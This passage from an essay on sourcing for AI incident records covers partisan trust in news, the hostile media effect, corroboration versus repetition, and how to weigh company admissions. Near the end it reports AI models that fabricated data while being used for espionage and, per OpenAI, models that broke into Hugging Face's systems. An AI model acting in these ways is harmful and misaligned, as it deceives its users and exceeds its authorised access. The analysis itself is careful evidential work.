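| Pew: at least some trust in information from national news organizations | 73% | 50% |
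| Pew: the same for local news organizations | 81% | 69% |
| Pew: the same for social media sites | 40% | 37% |

The Gallup figures come from a poll of September 1–17, reported in Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). Gallup asks how much people trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Its 2025 poll reached 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points for the whole sample, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025). Pew Research Center surveyed 5,193 adults on September 14–20 for *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party, while Gallup reports independents separately, at 31%.

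The gap between 22% and 50% for Republicans is probably due mostly to differences between the questions. People can have "some" trust in what a newspaper prints without thinking it reports everything fairly. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean 78% of Republicans would reject a particular fact because the Times reported it.

Trust also changes quickly. In Gallup's polls, Republicans' trust nearly tripled in a year, from 8% in 2025. In Pew's, it rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% the following March, just after Donald Trump returned to office, and was back at 44% by September 2025. News organizations can hardly have changed that much in a few months. A permanent list of sources acceptable to both parties would soon be out of date. Local news looks safer, since the parties' trust in it differs by 12 points, compared with 23 points for national news.

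The AIID relies heavily on the kinds of outlets that Republicans trust less. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted its sources as of May 2024 and found that the Guardian led with 143 reports, followed by The Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. None of the eight is a conservative outlet. Agarwal and Nene infer that incident databases may reflect the political leanings of those who submit or review cases, but they did not test whether this had changed any record. Researchers have measured the slant of individual outlets, which is different from how much readers trust them.

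### Why a fair record will still look biased

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how partisans judge the same coverage. They showed 144 Stanford students six segments of American television news, 36 minutes in all, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. The killers were members of a Lebanese militia allied with Israel, and people disagreed bitterly about Israel's responsibility. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or having mixed views.

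The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favor). Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same broadcasts favored the other side. Pro-Arab students estimated from memory that 42% of the references to Israel had been favorable and 26% unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16% and 57%. Partisans who knew more about the crisis saw more bias, so better-informed readers would not solve the problem.

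Other researchers have found the same effect many times. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined 34 studies in *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011) and found a moderate average correlation of about 0.3, so plenty of partisans don't react this way. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave people with strong views on genetically modified food the same text as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. The readers saw hostile bias in the article but not in the essay. Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference to partisans' worry about how a text with a large audience will affect other people. If so, an incident record that journalists and regulators consult will probably seem more hostile to partisans than the same paragraph in a private email.

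A fair record of a partisan controversy will therefore look biased to committed readers, so editors can't treat complaints as proof of a mistake. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a record is fair, either. In the Beirut study, both camps complained about broadcasts that neutral students thought leaned somewhat against Israel. The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli rating than to the pro-Arab one.

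### Whether trusting one's own side is reasonable

These findings might suggest that partisans simply reason badly. The philosopher Regina Rini disagrees, at least in part, in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017). Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn most political facts from others and can't check them, so they have to decide whom to believe.
2. It is reasonable to give more credence to people who seem good at answering the kind of question at issue.
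3. Members of a party share many values. Someone who thinks those values are right has a reason to think that fellow members judge questions of value well.
4. Many political statements mix fact with value. A person who passes on a story, for example, is also judging that it matters.
5. It can therefore be reasonable to believe a fellow partisan somewhat more readily on such matters.

Because Rini thinks that false stories can spread even among reasonable people, she looks for the remedy more in institutions than in scolding individuals. She suggests, for example, that social media platforms track how often each user shares disputed stories. She does not conclude that people may believe whatever their side tells them.

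The fourth premise limits the argument. Whether "oaicite" appears in a document doesn't depend on anyone's values, so shared values are no reason to trust a Democrat over a Republican about it. Values do matter in judging whether inaccurate pictures of Vikings harmed anyone. Rini's argument therefore supports partisan trust most strongly in disputes over whether an event deserves a record, somewhat less in disputes over blame, and hardly at all in disputes over what happened.

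People don't seem to respect this limit. In *Epistemic Spillovers* (2019), Joseph Marks, Eloise Copland, Eleanor Loh and colleagues had participants sort geometric shapes and let them consult others. Participants preferred advice from people who shared their politics, even when they had evidence that others were better at the task. Rini could reply that she is describing when partisan trust is reasonable, and that it wasn't reasonable here.

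Alex Worsnip's objection in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019) is more serious, because it applies even if a reader's favorite outlets never print anything false:

1. News outlets choose which stories to cover and how to frame them.
2. Their politics influence those choices, so they tend to neglect facts that are awkward for their own side.
3. A reader who follows outlets of one leaning gets a skewed selection of facts and can't easily correct for it, because the missing stories are invisible.
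4. Outlets of a different leaning will tend to neglect different facts.
5. Readers should therefore consult sources from more than one political side.

One reply is that the other side's outlets may be less accurate, so adding them may add errors. This has some force, but readers can consult such sources, as Worsnip asks, without believing them all equally. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) suggests a harder problem. Some people lack information only because they never come across it, and a wider choice of sources helps them. Others have learned to distrust outsiders in advance, so an article from the other side confirms their suspicion.

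Worsnip's argument mainly gives editors a reason to look for incidents that the usual sources ignore. A conservative site may be the first to notice a chatbot's political refusals, and a liberal site may be the first to notice a faulty government algorithm. The argument does not require a quota of articles from each side on an event that nobody denies. A Fox News story would add little to the health report's record unless it contained a new fact or a reply from the department.

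Rini's argument also applies to editors, who find people who share their values more credible and may be reasonable to do so. But a public database serves readers who don't share those values, so editors should word records to attribute judgments about blame and the importance of a harm to whoever made them. Databases can go further and use procedures for getting opposing camps to agree on the wording, but even these can't guarantee that every reader will accept the result.

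### What it means for a record to survive

A record survives a dispute if a critic can trace each claim to its sources, strike out the sources they reject, and see what remains, even if they dislike the result. This definition is more useful than requiring every reader to agree with the record, which the hostile media effect would make impossible for almost any political incident.

Striking out the rejected sources is a sensitivity check. Statisticians do something similar when they rerun an analysis without a questionable study to see whether the conclusion changes. For an incident record, let R be the set of sources that a critic rejects, and let S be any set of sources that would be enough to support a claim. The claim stands if

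S ∩ R = ∅ for at least one such S

The check requires that at least one sufficient set of sources contain no rejected source. A court ruling may be sufficient alone, while two anonymous tips may be too weak even together. Editors still have to judge which sets are sufficient.

Here is what happens to the two records if a reader rejects every news organization:

| Claim | What remains |
|---|---|
| Gemini produced inaccurate historical images | Stands on Raghavan's post, which is attached to the record |
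| Google's tuning contributed | Stands as Google's own account |
| Gemini failed to condemn pedophilia outright | Falls; only Fox News and the Daily Mail mention it in their headlines |
| The health report had faulty citations | Falls, because all three attached reports are from the press |
| Someone used ChatGPT for some citations | Falls for the same reason |

The health report's record is worse, although the evidence for its faulty citations is at least as good. Tuquero lists an archived copy of the report from May 28, 2025 (the day before officials began correcting it), a recording of Leavitt's briefing, and the table of contents of the *JAMA Pediatrics* issue that was supposed to contain the anxiety study. If an editor attached the archived copy and the table of contents, any reader could confirm that the issue did not include the study and search the report for "oaicite". Readers could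 then verify the faulty citations without relying on a journalist, and strongly infer that ChatGPT was used. They still would not know who compiled the citations.

The check measures how much a claim depends on the disputed sources, so a claim that fails may still be true. If only one newspaper can uncover a fact, the claim will fail for everyone who rejects that newspaper. A false claim can also pass, for instance when outlets on both sides repeat the same mistake.

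Striking out a distrusted source means giving its report a likelihood ratio of 1, but some partisans go further and treat a hostile newspaper's report as evidence that the opposite is true. A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and gives the report a ratio of 0.5 ends at 1 to 8, or about 11%. This is a stronger position than distrust because it assumes that the newspaper prints such stories more often when they are false than when they are true. A critic who holds it should have to argue for it separately.

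The hardest case for the definition is a reader who rejects every source, including court records, company statements and archived documents. This reader will accept none of the record's claims. The record can still survive in the limited sense that the reader can see which sources each claim rested on, and others can see how much the reader had to reject. But a carefully referenced invention would also survive in this sense, so the evidence still has to be adequate.

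Critics who reject every source also lose evidence they could use. A conservative who strikes out all the sources on the health report, including Google's statements, can no longer show that Gemini made the pictures. A liberal who refuses to believe any company or government document can no longer cite the health department's concession that its citations were wrong. Most partisans want to keep the evidence that helps their own side, and an editor can ask them to apply the same standard to both records.

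## Corroboration: when a second source adds evidence

To run a sensitivity check, an editor has to decide which sources would be enough to support a claim. A second source helps only if it brings information that the first did not. Corroboration is support for a claim from a further source that does not depend on the first, while repetition is the same information appearing again in another outlet. For example, a reader who finds one wire story on five websites still has only one source for the claim.

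Corroboration applies to individual claims rather than whole articles. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the firm and its opponents both support the claim that the motion was defective. The claim that AI produced some of the errors depends on Dietderich's letter, no matter how many newspapers quoted it.

Incident databases show how many reports each incident has, which makes repetition look like corroboration. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the AIID held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025, about five each, and one incident had 58. Those 58 reports could all go back to one press release, even though the count looks like overwhelming support. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid "derivative rewrites" and warn against "redundant syndications", but both take some work to spot.

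Yousif, Aboody and Keil found in *Any consensus will do* that people fail to distinguish a true consensus, in which several sources reach a conclusion separately, from a false one that goes back to a single source. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes how a Sydney team repeated the test with articles about an invented tax policy. Participants rated how far they agreed that the policy would help the economy, and the two kinds of consensus again convinced them equally. An editor who attaches ten copies of a story to a record will therefore make the record more persuasive without adding evidence.

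### How much a partly dependent report adds

The reader in the earlier examples began at 20% and gave a newspaper's report a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent reports raised the reader's estimate to 94%, while one report and two copies of it raised it only to 50%. Editors often can't tell whether a second newspaper copied the first or did its own reporting, and in that case the second report counts for more than a copy but less than an independent report.

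Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second newspaper copied the first. If it copied, it would run the story whether or not the claim is true. If it did its own work, it would run the story in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% where it is false. Once the first newspaper has published, the second will therefore publish in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of cases where the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% where it is false. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if it had certainly done its own work.

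| Chance that the second newspaper copied | Ratio of its report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a one-in-four chance of copying cuts the ratio almost in half. An independent report is valuable because it probably would not have appeared if the claim were false, and possible copying makes that much less certain. If a third newspaper also had an even chance of copying the first, all three reports together would leave the reader 69% confident, far short of 94%.

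Copying is only one way sources can depend on one another. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with the same background. Reporters share evidence when they read the same court filing, and confer when they compare notes outside the courtroom. Two technology reporters who have the same training and trust the same industry experts may make the same mistake without ever speaking. Pilditch and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same pattern of agreement, so an editor can't identify the kind of dependence from matching stories alone. They also report that people tend to overlook the redundancy of shared evidence but judge the effect of shared backgrounds somewhat better.

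### Goldman's argument and the replies

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard argument against counting heads in *Experts* (2001), which considers whether someone who knows little about a subject should side with the greater number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does. The same is true of a rumor if everyone who passes it on has uncritically accepted it from someone else.

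Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Written for two reports, X and Y, of the same claim, his formula is:

ratio of X and Y together = [P(X if true) / P(X if false)] × [P(Y if true, given X) / P(Y if false, given X)]

The first fraction measures the evidence X provides alone, and the second measures what Y adds. If Y's author repeats everything in X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that someone who repeats X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. He calls this person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if its author is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

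Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. Y's author may bypass X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y's author may start from X but test it, for example by thinking of objections that X's author never considered and finding that they fail. A newspaper tests a rival's story in this way when it calls the hospital, reads the log or interviews another witness. A smaller number of reports can thus outweigh a larger one if their reporters are more reliable or more independent.

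Editors often don't know how a report came about, and philosophers disagree about what to assume in that case. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent. Goldman replied that people in one field very often share influences even when they have no direct contact. His caution suits news reporting, where journalists regularly read one another's work. An editor who can't find the origin of a later report should group it with the earlier one until somebody shows that it had a separate origin.

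Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule. Alves and Posselt, in their survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's argument using the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who repeat the forecast may know nothing about the weather but know that this forecaster has a good record. In that case, their agreement gives an outsider some reason to trust the forecast.

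Coady is right that such followers add evidence, but Goldman's formula can account for them. Suppose a newspaper quotes an anonymous official who says an AI system was in use during an accident. An editor thinks the official is equally likely to know the facts or to be repeating office talk. An informed official would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An uninformed one would say it half the time in both cases. Averaging the two kinds of official gives 65% if the claim is true and 35% if it is false. That ratio of about 1.9 raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 32%.

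A second newspaper then interviews the same official and checks whether this person had access to the records. Suppose an informed official passes the check 90% of the time and an uninformed one 30%. The two reports together now have a ratio of about 2.6, which brings the reader to 40%. The second report adds evidence because it makes it more likely that the official is informed. But even if a hundred newspapers repeated the check and removed all doubt that the official was informed, the reader could not get past 50%, the probability given a statement from an informed official. Only a source other than the official can raise the probability further.

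In a 2013 objection, described in Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it "autonomously", by assessing its reliability and watching for contrary evidence. Autonomous followers usually add some support because their agreement shows that they examined the source and found it good enough. Parrots add none, which Lackey attributes to their irrationality, so she sees no need for a separate principle that dependent opinions don't count.

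Barnett answers with a case in which nobody repeats anyone else's judgment. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. Dawn calls a passing chicken female, and everyone else calls it male. An onlooker should still be undecided, because millions of people using one method have in effect produced one result. The same problem would arise if ten newsrooms ran a suspicious document through the same AI-detection program. Together they would have little more evidence than one of them, even though each ran its own test.

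This seems to me the right verdict on the dispute as far as news is concerned.

Coady and Lackey show that someone who follows a source adds some evidence if they check it. Barnett shows that even honest, careful people can add almost no evidence if they all use the same method.

Under Barnett's proposed test, two opinions are worth only as much as one if an outsider who learns the first can predict the second with certainty. Editors should be careful about loosening "with certainty" to "almost with certainty". Two eyewitnesses who are each right 99 times out of 100 will nearly always agree, yet the second still multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 99. It is safer to ask whether the second source would have reported the same thing if the claim had been false.

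### Reports that go against an outlet's leaning

Reports from two independent outlets can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Suppose one newspaper is hostile to an AI company and another is friendly to it. The hostile paper reports 90% of the harms the company's system causes, but also 45% of false accusations. The friendly paper reports only 30% of true harms and 3% of false accusations. A report in the hostile paper is therefore 0.9 / 0.45 = 2 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, while a report in the friendly paper is 0.3 / 0.03 = 10 times as likely.

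Suppose 20 of 100 accusations are true. The hostile paper prints 18 of the true ones and 36 of the 80 false ones, so a third of its stories are right. The friendly paper prints six true ones and, on average, 2.4 false ones, so about 71% of its stories are right. The friendly paper misses most of the harm, but the accusations it prints are much more likely to be true.

A paper's silence is also evidence, and its ratio comes from the percentages of true and false cases the paper doesn't report. The friendly paper is silent in 70% of true cases and 97% of false ones, a ratio of about 0.72. The hostile paper is silent in 10% of true cases and 55% of false ones, a ratio of about 0.18.

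| A reader who starts at 20% and learns that | ends at |
|---|---|
| the hostile paper reported the harm | 33% |
| the friendly paper reported it | 71% |
| both reported it independently | 83% |
| the hostile paper reported it and the friendly one did not | 27% |
| the friendly paper did not report it | 15% |
| the hostile paper did not report it | 4% |

The friendly paper's silence lowers the probability only from 33% to 27%, because that paper would have ignored seven out of ten true cases anyway. Partisans sometimes mistake this kind of silence for a refutation. The hostile paper's silence is much stronger evidence against the accusation, but the calculation assumes that the paper knew of it, so its silence proves little on the first morning. An editor who doubts an accusation should check whether the outlets most eager to print it have done so and, if not, find out why.

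A report is not strong merely because it is surprising. If the friendly paper printed 30% of true accusations and 15% of false ones, its ratio would be 2, no better than the hostile paper's. An outlet's leaning also depends on the subject. Conservative sites were the hostile outlets in the Gemini affair, but a conservative site that exposed the health report's invented studies would have been reporting against its leaning. (The measurement of slant is a separate problem, and so is the case of a company that speaks against its own interest.)

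The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the theory in 1985 with a model of a decision maker who has imperfect advisers. He also concluded that, under reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should favor some sources over others even if biased advice costs no less and has no value of its own. Myers (1998) applies the theory to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that when an adviser who usually favors a policy recommends against it, leaders learn of a danger that a neutral adviser could not have signaled as well.

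The newspaper example shows how that can happen. Suppose a regulator will open an inquiry only if the probability of harm passes 50%. Reading the hostile paper alone could never change the decision, because it would leave the probability at either 33% or 4%. Reading the friendly paper could raise it to 71%. This gives people who read only friendly papers a better excuse than one might expect. But a regulator who relied only on them would miss 14 of the 20 true cases, the kind of loss Worsnip had in mind when he urged people to diversify their sources.

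Newspaper readers seem to discount predictable opinions. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) combined daily polls from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns with the dates on which newspapers endorsed a candidate. Their sample had 32,014 people, who read 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. They estimated each paper's leaning from its owner and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They put the chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000 at 90% for the New York Times, 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News.

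Knight and Chiang then compared readers polled before an endorsement with readers polled after it. The Times's endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas paper's endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1% of readers. Surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3%. When they put credibility and the bare fact of an endorsement into the same model, only credibility had a statistically significant effect. Some of their checks gave weaker results. For instance, the effect was no longer significant when they judged a paper's leaning by the residents of its market rather than its readers. The Review of Economic Studies published a later version by Chiang and Knight in 2011 with the same main finding.

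Endorsements are opinions, so they are an imperfect guide to how people treat reports of fact. Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) is a closer test. It examines the false rumor that Barack Obama's health law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with officials. In May 2010, 1,596 Americans read either nothing or one of four news stories. One story contained only the rumor. The other three added a rebuttal by medical and retirees' associations, either alone or with a quotation from a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman.

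Fifty-eight percent of those who read the Republican's rebuttal rejected the rumor, compared with 50% of those who read nothing. In the full sample, though, the three rebuttals did not differ significantly from one another. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's rebuttal worked best for both Democrats and Republicans, but its lead over the Democrat's could have been chance. A week later, rejection had fallen by about 10 points among those who read the Republican's rebuttal, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Berinsky concludes that corrections work best when they come from an unlikely source, but his results support that only weakly and suggest that readers soon forget who the source was.

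An editor still has good reason to look for reports that go against an outlet's leaning. A reader who rejects every hostile newspaper will often accept a friendly one, so the claim can pass the sensitivity check. The editor should first find out where the friendly paper got its facts. If both papers ran the same wire story, the friendly one added only its decision to print, which is some evidence for the claim if its editors would have held back a story they doubted.

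### Source rules in war datasets and newsrooms

People who count war deaths face the same problem with more at stake. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project that has recorded violent civilian deaths since the 2003 invasion, began by requiring two independent agencies to publish a report before it entered the count. Its founders said they relied on an interconnected world press to correct its own mistakes, but agencies that read one another can also copy errors. When reports differ on the number killed, the project gives a minimum and a maximum. When an official says they cannot confirm any deaths, the project sensibly does not treat that as a report that nobody died.

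The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which covers organized violence worldwide, records the news report for each event and, in a separate field, the original source behind it, such as the police or an eyewitness. Researchers can therefore see when several articles go back to one police statement. ACLED, another large conflict dataset, can include an event based on a single report. It names its sources, and its coders prefer the more conservative figure when reports of deaths conflict. Neither approach removes doubt, but a critic can check both more easily than a bare assurance that two sources agreed.

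The Associated Press allows an anonymous source only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, and only for information, not opinion, that is vital to the story and unavailable on other terms. It normally wants more than one such source, with rare exceptions for an authoritative person who gives very detailed information. AP editors can apply this rule because they can find out who the sources are. A database editor who reads "a senior official" in two newspapers can't tell whether both papers spoke to the same person, so the same rule would not protect the database as well.

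### Tracing reports to their origin

An editor can do something similar to UCDP's coding with an ordinary spreadsheet. The work has to be done claim by claim:

1. Write down one claim and copy the sentence in each report that supports it. Leave out reports that only mention the subject.
2. Note the person or document behind each sentence. Agency credits, bylines, links and phrases such as "told Reuters" or "according to the complaint" usually reveal it.
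3. Follow the links back to the earliest item. A story may cite a newspaper that cites a blog that quotes a court filing, in which case the filing is the origin.
4. Compare wording, figures and mistakes. Shared errors are better signs of copying than shared facts, because independent reporters will agree about what is true but seldom invent the same mistake.
5. Put anonymous officials from the same institution into one group unless the reporters make clear that they spoke to different people.
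6. Group the reports by origin and count each group once. Note anything that a report adds for itself, such as a second interview.

The fourth step needs some judgment. Two articles in AIM's entry on Gemini have the same headline because one site repeated a Fox Business story, and that is conclusive. Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian all left Sullivan & Cromwell's manual mistakes out of their opening sentences, but each reporter could have done this independently to keep the sentence short.

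Suppose an editor has eight reports that an AI system was in use during an accident. Five carry the same wire story, which quotes a police officer, and a sixth quotes the same officer directly. The seventh has an interview with a technician, and the eighth cites a maintenance log attached to a lawsuit. If the editor starts with a probability of 20% and gives each report a likelihood ratio of 4, counting all eight as independent multiplies the odds by 65,536 and raises the probability above 99.99%. Grouping the reports by origin leaves three origins (the officer, the technician and the log) and a probability of 94%. If the technician had learned of the system only from the officer, two origins would remain and the probability would be 80%.

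These figures are illustrations, and editors are unlikely to be able to calculate exact ones. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard mathematical tools work well for a few sources with known connections but currently cannot represent a network in which the sources also talk to one another, as journalists on the same story do. Sorting reports into groups is cruder, but it lets a critic dispute a particular grouping, for instance by showing that the technician never spoke to the officer.

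### A two-source rule on three cases

A simple rule that every claim needs two sources would be easy to explain to critics. It gives poor results in some common situations.

Two newspapers report on the same evening that a hospital's AI triage system was running when a patient died, and both cite an unnamed hospital official. The claim satisfies the rule, even though it has only one origin. As calculated earlier, the second newspaper may add a little evidence if it checked that the official had access to the records. The editor should attribute the claim to a hospital official and not write that two sources confirmed it.

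Suppose the only evidence is the hospital's system log, which a court has authenticated. The rule rejects the claim, although the log is better evidence than the two newspaper stories together. If such a log is 100 times as likely to show the system running when it was running as when it was not, a reader who starts out 20% confident in the claim ends at 96%. Two fully independent newspaper reports, each 4 times as likely to appear if the claim is true, would bring the same reader to only 80%. Authentication shows that the log is genuine, but not that its clock was right or that anyone read the system's advice, so a second source would be most useful on those points. For a claim about a document's contents, such as whether the health report contained "oaicite", the document is enough.

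Finally, forty users post screenshots in which a chatbot insults a religious group. The rule accepts the claim after the second screenshot, but anyone can fake a screenshot, and many of the forty may be copies. If a screenshot has a ratio of only 1.5, one original and 39 reposts raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 27%. Ten screenshots made separately would raise it to about 94%. The editor therefore needs to know how many people saw the chatbot do it, and can't tell that from the number of posts. Different prompts, dates and wording suggest separate users, as do links to conversations stored on the company's site. An editor can also try the prompts, preferably before the company changes the model.

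A better rule would require an editor to have either one document that readers can check or two reports with separate origins before stating a claim as fact. With less, the AIID can still open a record, since one adequate source is enough for inclusion, but the editor should name the kind of source and attribute the claim. A line such as "eight reports, three origins" beside the claim would let readers who distrust one origin subtract it and see how many remain.

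## Company admissions as evidence

Editors who want a document that hostile readers can check often look first for an admission, a statement in which a developer or deployer concedes a fact about its own system or conduct. Readers who reject every newspaper may still accept an admission, since few people expect a company to invent facts that make it look bad. But companies often concede one fact and withhold another, and some concessions do them no harm.

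### Event, AI involvement, cause and fault

"The company admitted it" can mean four different things:

- The company concedes the event. Its chatbot did send the message.
- The company concedes AI involvement. A model wrote the message, not an employee.
- The company concedes the cause. A change that its engineers made led the model to write it.
- The company concedes fault. The engineers should have tested the change first.

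A company's admission can stop at any point on this list. Dietderich, writing for Sullivan & Cromwell, admitted nearly everything on it. Google admitted what caused Gemini's strange pictures but denied any intent, and the US health department admitted only that the event happened.

Apologies, fixes and settlements usually admit less than people think. A company that says it is "sorry for your experience" has admitted at most that something happened. A company that changes its chatbot after a complaint may be repairing a defect, or may just want the complaints to stop. Defendants who settle lawsuits often deny wrongdoing in the settlement itself, so the AI Incident Database's editors still call the wrongdoing alleged. An editor should therefore quote the sentence that makes the admission. If the editor can't find one, the record should not say the company admitted anything.

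### How American courts treat a party's own words

American courts have rules for using a company's admissions as evidence. The reasons for these rules matter more to an editor than the rules themselves, because only some of the reasons concern whether a statement is likely to be true.

Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including those the opponent's employees made about their work. The usual justification is that a party cannot fairly object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The statement need not have been damaging when the speaker made it, so a plaintiff can quote a company's favorable press release as well as its apology. Courts admit these statements without deciding whether they are reliable.

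Rule 804(b)(3) depends on reliability. It covers speakers who are unavailable to testify, whether or not they are parties to the case. A court can admit a statement if it was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. If the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability and is offered in a criminal case, the court also needs corroborating circumstances.

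The Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court held that judges must consider each remark in such a confession separately and admit only those that incriminate the speaker, because people often mix lies with truths that damage themselves. Editors can use the same method. If a company writes that its model caused harm because a supplier had set up the test badly, the admission about the model deserves extra weight, but the claim about the supplier does not.

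Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use later safety repairs to prove negligence or a defect. People also make repairs after pure accidents, so a repair is weak evidence of fault, and companies might put off repairs if juries could hold them against the company. Rule 408 similarly bars using settlement offers, or what people say while negotiating, to prove that a claim is valid. A defendant may pay just to end a dispute, and courts want people to negotiate freely. Editors don't have to encourage repairs or settlements, so they can record both with their dates, but they should not treat either as proof of fault.

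These rules also affect what companies publish. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which shows what failed and what engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company that publicly concedes cause or fault therefore takes a risk, which makes the concession more credible. The same risk leads other companies to say as little as they can.

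### The criterion of embarrassment

Historians of early Christianity use a similar principle, called the criterion of embarrassment. The Gospels say that John the Baptist baptized Jesus. This was awkward for early Christians, because John baptized people for the forgiveness of their sins and because the story could suggest that he outranked Jesus. Early Christians are therefore unlikely to have invented it.

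John P. Meier used the criterion of embarrassment in *A Marginal Jew* (1991) but also warned about its limits. Jesus' cry from the cross, asking why God had forsaken him, sounds shameful to modern readers, but early Christians may not have found it embarrassing, because it is the opening line of Psalm 22 and they used the psalms to explain his death. In a 2012 essay, Rafael Rodríguez doubted that modern scholars can reliably tell what embarrassed the first Christians. A writer embarrassed by a story could also have left it out.

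Companies have press offices and lawyers who decide what to publish. If a damaging fact appears in a company's blog post, somebody decided that publishing it was better than the alternative. Damaging admissions are stronger evidence when they appear in documents the company did not choose to release, such as internal emails that come out in a lawsuit.

### Does the admission hurt the company?

The argument for trusting admissions has two premises and a conclusion:

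1. Companies rarely invent facts that damage them.
2. This statement damages the company that made it.
3. So the statement is probably true.

The first premise is sound, except when a company makes a mistake in a hurry. The problem is usually the claim that the statement damages the company.

An AI company's admission of an incident can also advertise its product. When OpenAI conceded in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it described the incident as "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That phrase may alarm customers and investors but also attract them.

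In other admissions, the company blames someone else, such as a user or supplier. Some companies publish because they know a worse story is coming and want to tell it first. A company that wants new laws, or wants to avoid them, may publish whatever supports its case.

In each of these situations, the company might have made the statement even if it were exaggerated. The statement therefore doesn't get the extra weight that the earlier calculation gave a friendly newspaper's report of harm. It is an ordinary claim by an interested party, which doesn't make it false.

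### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers using its Claude model had tried to spy on about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each operation. Chinese officials rejected the accusation.

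Anthropic conceded that Claude had helped spies, which is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. It also implied that Claude could do the work of a team of hackers, and skeptics focused on that claim. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

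When Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation in response to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, here by getting rules that smaller or open-source rivals could not afford to follow. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of the same thing a month earlier.

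Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already answered Sacks in October. He wrote that startups were among the company's most important customers and that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's new AI law for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush startups, but it can't show that the espionage happened as described, because Amodei wrote it before the report came out.

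Judging the report's claims separately, as the Supreme Court did with the parts of Harris's confession, is more useful than arguing about motives. Anthropic also wrote that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which limited how far the attackers could rely on it. A company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to say so, so this admission deserves more weight than the 80 to 90% figure. A skeptic could answer that admitting a modest flaw makes the rest more believable. Because Anthropic named none of the targets, outsiders could not check the central claims. The events of 2026 made it much easier to believe that AI agents can do such work, but they did not confirm this campaign.

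### xAI's statements about Grok

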